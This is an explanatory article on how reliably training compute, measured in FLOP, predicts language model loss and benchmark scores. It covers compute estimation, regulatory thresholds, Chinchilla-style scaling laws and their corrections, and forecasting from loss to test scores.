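# How reliably training compute predicts a language model's capabilities

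## What training compute is and what it is asked to predict

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (38 followed by 24 zeros) in the main stage of training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

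Outsiders can estimate training compute without access to the model, so lawmakers use it as a stand-in for what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. But compute measures the amount of arithmetic done in training, not ability. How well it predicts ability is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "predicts" means.

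### The basic terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and Meta's model has 405 billion. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. At each point in a very large body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Meta pretrained its model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

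The loss is the average error of these predictions, and lower is better. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives a probability of 1/2 to the correct next token and 1/4 to the correct one after that, the errors in base 2 are 1 bit and 2 bits, so the loss over the pair is 1.5 bits. The amount of text in a token varies between models. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters on a sample of English, while its predecessor's average 3.17, so the same number of Llama 3 tokens covers about 24% more text. Researchers who compare models with different tokens therefore often state the loss per byte of text, as *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) does.

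Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, suit human preferences and write better code. It can matter a lot. On MMLU-Pro, a test of hard exam questions, Meta's pretrained 405B model scored 61.6% and the post-trained version 73.3%, though Meta averaged the two scores in slightly different ways. The figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers only pretraining. Leaving out post-training hardly mattered when European legislators drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of the total, according to a joint essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, and Google DeepMind staff.

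MMLU-Pro is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks are the usual way to measure downstream capability, which is what a model can do on tasks people care about, as opposed to its loss.

### Counting from the model

There are two main ways to get a compute figure. One needs only the size of the model and the amount of text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, requires two calculations at every layer, one for the parameters and one for the layer's inputs. Each takes about as much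 compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives the same derivation.

For Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is Meta's own figure. The formula also works for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 3.15 × 10²³, and the table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. Developers may well have used the same formula to calculate the totals they publish, in which case the agreement is not independent evidence that the formula is accurate.

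The formula mainly leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention needs more compute per token as passages get longer. *CWM* gives the extra compute per token as 6 × S × d × L, where S is the length of the passage in tokens, d the width of the network and L the number of layers. With Meta's published values (8,192, 16,384 and 126), this adds about 4%. Passages of 128,000 tokens would add two thirds, but Meta trained on long passages only for about 800 billion tokens near the end of training, so attention raises the total by less than a tenth.

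A larger mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these, N must count only the parameters active for a given token, as *UberWeb* (2026) notes; using the full parameter count would overestimate the compute. The same paper's table of open models also shows that very different models can have similar training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens comes to 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens comes to 5.4 × 10²² FLOP.

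### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

C = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second that a chip could perform if it never waited. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from other chips, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains.

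Meta's model card for the family, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, on NVIDIA's H100. That is about 78 days of continuous work for the 16,384 chips that Meta used at most. NVIDIA puts the chip's peak speed at 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format for which Meta states its utilisation. That utilisation was 38–43%, and 41% in the main configuration on 16,384 chips. So:

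30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost a fifth more than the other method gave. Idle time probably explains part of the difference. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them from faulty hardware, and says that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the chip-hours include the idle time, deducting 10% lowers the hardware estimate to about 4.1 × 10²⁵. Counting the computation used for attention raises the other estimate to about 4.0 × 10²⁵. Meta's model card gives only a single total for chip-hours, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

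Outsiders seldom have such good inputs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database, gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large runs. Applied to Meta's chip-hours alone, that range gives an estimate between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Guessing the wrong number format causes a larger error, since the H100's peak speed doubles in an 8-bit format. For these reasons, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it can. It considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, with 90% confidence, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports, is among the speculative ones. According to PPC Land, the European Commission's guidelines allow developers to use either method but call for a result accurate to within 30%, a standard Meta's two figures would meet.

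When almost nothing about a model is public, Epoch AI instead infers its training compute from its benchmark scores. Using these estimates to show that compute predicts scores would be circular, and Epoch AI itself warns against including them.

### Why outsiders rely on it

Despite these problems, the main reason to use training compute is that the alternatives are harder to obtain. A developer sets the compute budget before the model exists. Meta, for example, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP as given and then calculated what size of model would make the best use of it. Using that compute leaves physical traces. By Epoch AI's formula for power draw, 16,384 H100s and the equipment around them need about 23 megawatts, and Meta reports that its chips, by pausing and restarting together, could change a data centre's consumption by tens of megawatts in an instant. A FLOP is also the same unit in every data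 centre, so compute figures can be compared across developers in a way that developers' own descriptions of their models cannot. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to the law firm Slaughter and May, but uses it because it lacks a better measure.

### The chain from compute to danger

Judging a model's danger from its training compute, measured in FLOP, takes four inferences. The first is from compute to loss, which researchers predict with fitted formulas called scaling laws. The second is from loss to test scores. The third is from test scores to capability in use, where people bring their own prompts, tools and patience. The fourth is from capability in use to whether the model could enable severe harm, chiefly through cyber attacks, biological or chemical weapons, or autonomous AI research. Some analysts fit test scores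 directly to compute, but their predictions can still fail if the relationship between compute and loss, or between loss and test scores, changes.

The same training compute produced very different scores for Meta's model on different tests. The model scored 96.9% on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page of results for the model, lists scores of 51% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 8% on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. Meta also ran separate tests for dangerous capabilities instead of inferring them from the FLOP count. It tested whether the model would help malicious actors with chemical and biological weapons, and whether it could carry out parts of a ransomware attack on its own.

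### Three claims in one phrase

"Compute predicts capability" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim that training compute predicts capabilities can mean that a developer can forecast its own next model. Meta trained a series of small models on budgets of up to 10²² FLOP, fitted curves to the results with some added data from its older Llama 2 models, and forecast how the 405B model would do on ARC Challenge with 3,800 times as much compute. Meta reports that the forecast was only slightly too low. The extrapolation was long, but scores were already close to the maximum, which made the forecast easier. The pretrained 70B model reached 92.9% and the 405B model 96.1%. More importantly, Meta knew its own data, architecture and training recipe, and controlled nearly everything besides scale.

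A regulator who compares companies has no such control and needs compute to rank models from different developers, which is a much stronger demand. Epoch AI observes that benchmark scores follow compute well when a developer scales up one family of models, and less well when the models differ in design, data or training, although a correlation remains. Ranking by compute also becomes less reliable over time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 3rd of 67 models at its release and now ranks 162nd of 240, with the same training compute. This drop contradicts a ranking by compute if many of the models that overtook it used less compute, but not if they all used more.

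The remaining claim is that models trained on a given amount of compute almost never score above a certain level. This claim sets only an upper limit, so if a developer used 10²⁶ FLOP to train on bad data and got a poor model, the result would be a counterexample to the ranking claim but not to this one. A model that performed very well with little training compute would be evidence against it. Legal thresholds rely mostly on this claim, since they exempt models that fall below the line. Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind similarly suggest that compute might serve to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, without claiming that it predicts exactly what those models can do.

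### How to measure reliability

Each of these claims has its own natural yardstick. For forecasts it is the size of the error. Suppose a formula predicts scores of 60, 70 and 80 for three models, which then score 62, 69 and 71. The misses are 2, 1 and 9 points. The mean absolute error is their plain average, 4 points. The root-mean-square error squares the misses first, averages the squares and takes the square root:

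√((4 + 1 + 81) / 3) ≈ 5.4 points

It is higher because squaring gives the one large miss more weight. A large gap between the two measures suggests that a formula is usually close but occasionally far off.

For rankings, researchers mostly use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise together along a straight line. They use the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase counts as an equal step. Three models at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP with scores of 20, 30 and 40 have a correlation of 1. If the last two scores are swapped, it drops to 0.5. A variant, rank correlation, uses only the order. A high correlation can be less informative than it seems. If two models at 10²⁰ FLOP score 20 and 40, and two at 10²⁵ score 70 and 90, the correlation is 0.93, even though models with identical compute differ by 20 points. The correlation is high because the sample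 spans five orders of magnitude, so it is little help to a regulator comparing two models near the same threshold.

The measure used for limits is a quantile, the score that a stated share of models do not exceed. Suppose ten models of equal compute score 31, 35, 38, 40, 42, 45, 47, 50, 52 and 70. Their average is 45, and their 90% quantile is 52, because nine of the ten score 52 or less. The capability boundary is a very high quantile, such as the 98% quantile, of the scores of all models with a given pretraining compute. By definition, a few models will lie above the boundary, just as the model scoring 70 lies above the 90% quantile here, so the boundary does not guarantee that any particular model will stay below it. Estimating a 98% quantile precisely takes a large sample, because the estimate depends on the best few models.

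## From compute to loss

When a developer scales up a single training recipe, the pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers can extend to predict the loss of a larger model. The most widely used scaling law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants, which researchers estimate by training many models and finding the values that best reproduce their losses. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Their result was:

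L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant E, here 1.69, is a floor that no amount of compute removes. It exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, so even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability between them. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. (These losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

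DeepMind's Gopher, for example, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Training a larger model on the same text could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.05, however much compute DeepMind used, while training on more text could lower it by up to 0.25.

### Splitting a compute budget

Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget C has to trade parameters against tokens. To find the best trade, replace D in the scaling law with C/(6N), which leaves N as the only unknown, and set the derivative to zero. The result is:

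αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If the developer makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less text to stay within budget, the size term shrinks by about α percent and the data term grows by about β percent. At the best split, these two changes cancel, so shifting the split in either direction doesn't help.

Combining this condition with C = 6ND shows how a growing budget should be divided (∝ means "grows in proportion to"):

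N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 1/2, and the model and its training text should grow at the same rate. At the best split the size term and the data term also keep a fixed ratio to each other, so the whole excess loss, L − E, shrinks as fast as 1/N^α does. Substituting the formula for N gives the result that Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also derive:

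L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Multiplying compute by ten therefore reduces the excess loss to 10^(−0.154), or about 70%, of its previous value. Halving the excess loss takes about 90 times the compute.

### Correcting the constants

The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that they implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, and the model they built to test their law, pointed to about 20. The published margins of error were also suspiciously narrow. Margins that tight would have required some 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the losses of 240 models from the colours of the dots in a published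 plot and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. Hoffmann and colleagues have since confirmed that their fitting program stopped before it found the best values.

With the corrected exponents, ten times the compute leaves about 66% of the excess loss instead of 70%, and halving the excess takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90. Loss still falls steadily, but each reduction takes much more compute. The improvement is small in absolute terms. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter test model, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, and ten times the compute would lower it to 1.92. A loss of 1.97 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 14%. At the loss floor, this figure would be only about 16%. Only test scores can show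 whether such small changes in loss go with large changes in ability.

The floor, E, is less certain than the predicted losses. For Chinchilla, the two versions of the formula differ by only 0.04 in predicted loss, but the published version puts the excess at 0.25 and the corrected one at 0.16. Nobody can observe the floor directly, so a statement such as "66% of the excess remains" depends on the estimate of E. The gap between the two versions' predicted losses also grows with compute. At Chinchilla's compute, just under 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the lowest achievable loss is 1.93 under the published version and 1.97 under the corrected one. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the figures are 1.80 and 1.88.

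### Bigger models or more text?

Two years before Hoffmann and colleagues, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave very different advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when compute was used optimally, loss was proportional to C^(−0.050). Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Their formula has no floor, so the predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows, although they acknowledged that the real curve would have to flatten before then.

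Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.73, and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. This implies that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size. With an exponent of 0.50, the same developer should increase both model size and text about 3.2-fold.

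The earlier advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The later law implies that models like GPT-3 and Gopher were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this directly. Using 10²¹ FLOP for each, they trained one model with 4.74 billion parameters, the size Kaplan's law recommended, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model reached the lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 collections of text they compared, and it answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. Some of this improvement may have come from Chinchilla's newer optimiser (the procedure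 that adjusts the parameters), which had lowered the loss in tests on smaller models.

Still, the split of compute between parameters and tokens has a large effect by itself. By the corrected formula, a developer could have matched Gopher's loss with about half its compute by training a 47-billion-parameter model on roughly 890 billion tokens. Someone who knew only the compute figures would have predicted the same loss for Gopher and Chinchilla.

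### How method produced the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their large disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model, so when they assessed a model early in its run, it had not yet benefited from the lower rate. This would make training on little text look worse than it is.

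Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the method step by step. These are their exponents on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

| Method | Exponent for best model size | Growth of model with 10× compute |
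|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 | 6.8× |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 5.1× |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 4.0× |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 3.7× |
| Tune optimiser settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 | 3.1× |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88. They arrived at 0.73 after a correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates.)

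The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count. This hardly matters for a large model, where it lowers the count by about 10%, but it lowers the count for the smallest models by about 90%, so they appeared to use much less compute than they did.

The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models could finish it only by training on more text than would otherwise have been best for them. Because the small models used too much text, the best amount of text seemed to grow only slowly with compute.

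Batch size caused a similar problem. Every model used the same large batch, so the best small runs lasted only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few.

Porian and colleagues found little support for Hoffmann's own explanation. Adding the decay moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final method reached 0.50 without any decay. They did find that decay lowers the loss considerably, but it has little effect on how to divide the budget.

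All the choices that mattered distorted the results of small models more than those of large ones, which tilts the whole curve. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found the same pattern when they deliberately altered the parameter counts in Hoffmann's data. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the exponents nearly unchanged, but adding or subtracting a fixed number moved α anywhere between 0.20 and 0.48, because a fixed amount changes a small model's count by a much larger percentage. The actual uncertainty about the counts mattered little, since the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with either the published counts or those from a standard formula, which differ by up to 15%.

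### Small experiments and long extrapolations

Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier survey that judged scaling laws unreliable when they are based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer. They argue that the real cause is poor tuning of the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size.

Researchers fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models of 67 to 134 million, and tested them on models of 268 million. For each size they tried many random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but predicted larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

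Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few combinations will therefore tend to overstate the loss of small models by an unpredictable amount. The search takes little compute at this scale. When the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, a single run of a billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters.

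Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each, while Porian and colleagues found that counting the last layer made a large difference. These findings are compatible because Lourie and colleagues looked at how well a law predicts loss, and Porian and colleagues looked at how it divides a compute budget between model size and data. Loss changes little near the best split, so a law can predict loss well and still be a poor guide to model size.

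Even with good tuning, these laws do not extrapolate far. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, mainly because the estimates of the floor varied widely. This uncertainty can reverse a practical conclusion. When they compared two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range, one placement was better at every size where the laws were reliable. The other would eventually overtake it if each placement had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

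The successful predictions in this experiment were for models up to eight times larger than any used in the fit. Llama 3.1 405B is about 1,500 times larger than the largest model in the study. Developers who forecast frontier models start from bigger experiments than these, but they face the same difficulty with the floor. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that it remains unclear why this kind of loss follows a power law, so developers also have no settled theory to rely on. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that their curve was bending at high compute, and they had only two comparable large models, Gopher and Chinchilla, to check it against.

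### One recipe, one body of text

A more basic problem for an outsider is that a scaling law describes how loss changes as one training recipe is scaled up on one kind of text. A developer with better methods gets a different curve and a lower loss from the same compute.

Even with the recipe held fixed, total compute determines the loss only if the developer divides it in a known way, and many developers depart from the best split on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. Take the earlier pair of models with about 5 × 10²² FLOP each, one with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the other with 1 billion and 9 trillion. If both followed the corrected formula, their losses would be 2.08 and 2.21, and a well-divided run could reach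 2.21 with less than a tenth of the compute. (This is a rough guide, as 9 trillion tokens is far more than any model in Hoffmann's data saw.)

Loss also depends on the training text. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 88 models on each of six datasets, ranging from web pages to computer code, and found that each dataset had its own scaling law. They could translate one law into another by pairing models of the same size and token count, and the translations still worked well for models with about 20 times the compute of any used in the fit. As few as eight training runs on a new dataset could be enough to make the translation, but someone who has only a compute figure can't do those runs.

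A low loss on one kind of text also does not guarantee a low loss on another. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on unfamiliar text, such as books and Wikipedia, exceeded its loss on familiar text by a roughly constant amount. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a wider range of text and found exceptions. When they trained models on web pages with little code, each further reduction in loss on web pages brought a smaller reduction in loss on code. Extrapolating this trend suggests that, even with unlimited compute, such a model would predict code worse than one trained on code.

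For the same reason, loss figures from different texts are not comparable. Chinchilla's loss is 0.34 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems, a difference that reflects the texts more than the model. The ranking of two models can also depend on the text. Chinchilla has a lower loss than Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters, on most of the collections where Hoffmann and colleagues compared them, but Jurassic-1 does better on the mathematics problems and on a collection of technical chat logs.

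A fair comparison therefore requires both models' losses on the same text, measured per byte. Outsiders often lack these numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues had to estimate losses from the colours in a plot, even though the paper they were studying was about predicting loss. This gave them each value only to within about 0.01, which is a fifth of the improvement the corrected formula predicts from giving Chinchilla ten times the compute.

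## From loss to test scores in controlled experiments

A developer who can predict a model's loss still needs to know how loss relates to test scores. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which one team trains many models with the same recipe and varies only their scale. Such teams have forecast the average score over many tests to within a few per cent, but their forecasts for individual tests have sometimes been badly wrong.

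### Forecasting in two steps

The usual method predicts loss from compute, and then the test score from the loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, using 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained models on each of three datasets, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, to check that the method did not depend on a particular dataset.

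For the step from compute to loss, they rewrote the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η) · C^−η

M is the number of training tokens per parameter, E is again the loss floor, and a, b and η are constants. Gadre and colleagues assumed that the size term and the data term have the same exponent, α. At any fixed M, both terms then shrink as C^−η, with η = α/2. Changing M changes the value in the bracket but not the exponent η. Forecasters can therefore apply the formula to models deliberately trained on more text than is best for their compute, as long as they know M.

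For the step from loss to scores, they used the error rate, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong, and averaged it over 17 tests:

Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, while k and γ determine how quickly the error rate falls as the loss falls. Each equal reduction in loss lowers the error rate by more than the one before. With the made-up constants ε = 0.9, k = 3 and γ = 0.7, losses of 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5 give error rates of 64%, 53% and 38%, so the first reduction lowers the error rate by 11 percentage points and the second by 15. If scores behave this way, the same small reduction in loss can improve a strong model's score more than a weak model's.

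Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss formula to five small models, and the error formula to the same five plus a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They then forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, which took about 20 times as much compute as the other six together. On RedPajama, the loss forecast was off by 0.7%. The table shows how far off the error-rate forecasts were, as a percentage of the true error rate. (If a model gets 20% of the questions wrong and the forecast was 30%, the miss is 50%.)

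| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA are sets of school science questions. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. The forecasts for these individual tests were poor, but the forecasts for the average across tests were very good, probably because the irregularities of different tests partly cancel out.

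The 0.05% error was partly luck, though. The same method missed the average by 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama. The method also relied heavily on the largest model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left that model out, the error on RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The largest remaining model had about 1/280 of the target's compute, instead of about 1/24. Loss can evidently be extrapolated much further than scores, since the loss forecast never used the omitted model and still came within 0.7%.

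The choice of tests also made scores easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues started from 46 tests and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. This excluded MMLU, where their models' scores stayed close to chance. They report that adding such tests does not invalidate their results, but a forecaster has no early signal to extrapolate for an ability that small models lack.

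### The forecasts for Llama 3 and GPT-4

Meta also forecast Llama 3.1 405B's score on ARC Challenge in two steps, but it used the loss on the correct answers to the test questions rather than the loss on general text. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), Meta first related this loss to training compute and then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Such a curve suits a multiple-choice test, where weak models score near chance and strong ones score near the maximum. The method is harder to apply when a model has to write a program or work out a number, because forecasters have no fixed list of answers whose probabilities they can compare.

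In 2023, OpenAI published a forecast of GPT-4's performance on such a test, a set of programming problems called HumanEval. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that produce a working program. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to the mean logarithm of the pass rate in smaller models and extrapolated to GPT-4 from runs with about a thousandth of the compute.

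The mean logarithm of the pass rate gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the mean logarithm is −1.20, which corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. A problem that the model never solves would make the mean infinite, so this measure works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem can get worse as models grow, even when the trend across problems is smooth.

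### A direct law from compute to scores

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, argue that forecasters can leave out the loss altogether. Their law is:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and A and α are constants fitted separately to each test. The law gives an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% with no compute towards 100% with unlimited compute. If α is 0.2 and a model scores 50%, ten times the compute divides −log Q by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, which raises the score to 65%. Over a longer range, successive tenfold increases in compute take the score from 1% to 6%, 18%, 33%, 50%, 65%, 76% and 84%.

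Since guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test, the law needs a correction there. Krajewski and colleagues subtract the chance score and rescale the rest:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

On a test with a chance score of 25%, a model that scores 70% has a Q′ of 0.45/0.75, or 60%.

The researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They fitted the main law to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, with 20 tokens per parameter, and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

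The forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across 12 benchmarks. The error was 0.7 points on ARC Challenge, 3.0 on HellaSwag, and 5.6, the largest, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. An error of a few points can still be large relative to the score. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was 1.5 points, but the models solved only about 11% of the problems, so the forecasts were off by 13% of the actual score.

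The evidence for this formula is weaker than the evidence that short forecasts work. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve, which can bend at one point, and it missed by 2.5 points on average. Each curve did better on six of the 12 benchmarks.

Krajewski and colleagues report a bigger advantage over the two-step method. The direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to compounding errors, since a mistake in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. However, this comparison seems to leave out mathematics and programming, because the averages for the direct law match those of just five benchmarks in their main results, all multiple-choice.

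Within the range of compute already tested, a curve based on loss accounted for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy between models on most benchmarks. Extending the curves beyond that range is harder.

Compute alone was enough for these forecasts because the ratio of tokens to parameters was fixed. For models with other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues had to replace compute with model size N and training tokens D:

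−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This version's predictions were off by an average of 1.8 points on runs held out of the fit because they used more than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP or had 160 tokens per parameter.

The training text mattered even more. Krajewski and colleagues trained another series of models with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP on C4, a dataset of general web text. The direct law again fitted well on eight benchmarks, but on mathematics and code these models did no better than chance. A forecaster using only their compute and the law from the mixed training text would have expected them to solve many of the problems.

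### How a probability becomes a mark

A language model's probabilities change smoothly with scale, but a multiple-choice test records only whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other choices. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified where in the scoring the connection with compute weakens. Using models from five families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely the result for each question followed compute within a family at each stage of scoring.

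Scoring starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The scoring program then divides this by the total probability of the answers on offer, so that their shares add up to 100%. The model gets the mark if the correct answer has the largest share. Here is a made-up question with four choices, answered by three models of one family:

| | Small model | 10× the compute | 100× the compute |
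|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Natural logarithm of that probability | −3.91 | −3.22 | −2.53 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Mark | right | wrong | right |

The logarithm of the correct answer's probability rises in equal steps, so its correlation with the logarithm of compute is 1. The share falls and then recovers, and both it and the mark have a correlation of 0 with compute. Each model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the last model did, but the middle one loses the mark because the probability of one wrong answer also rose.

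On ARC Challenge, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the available choices reduced that share to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

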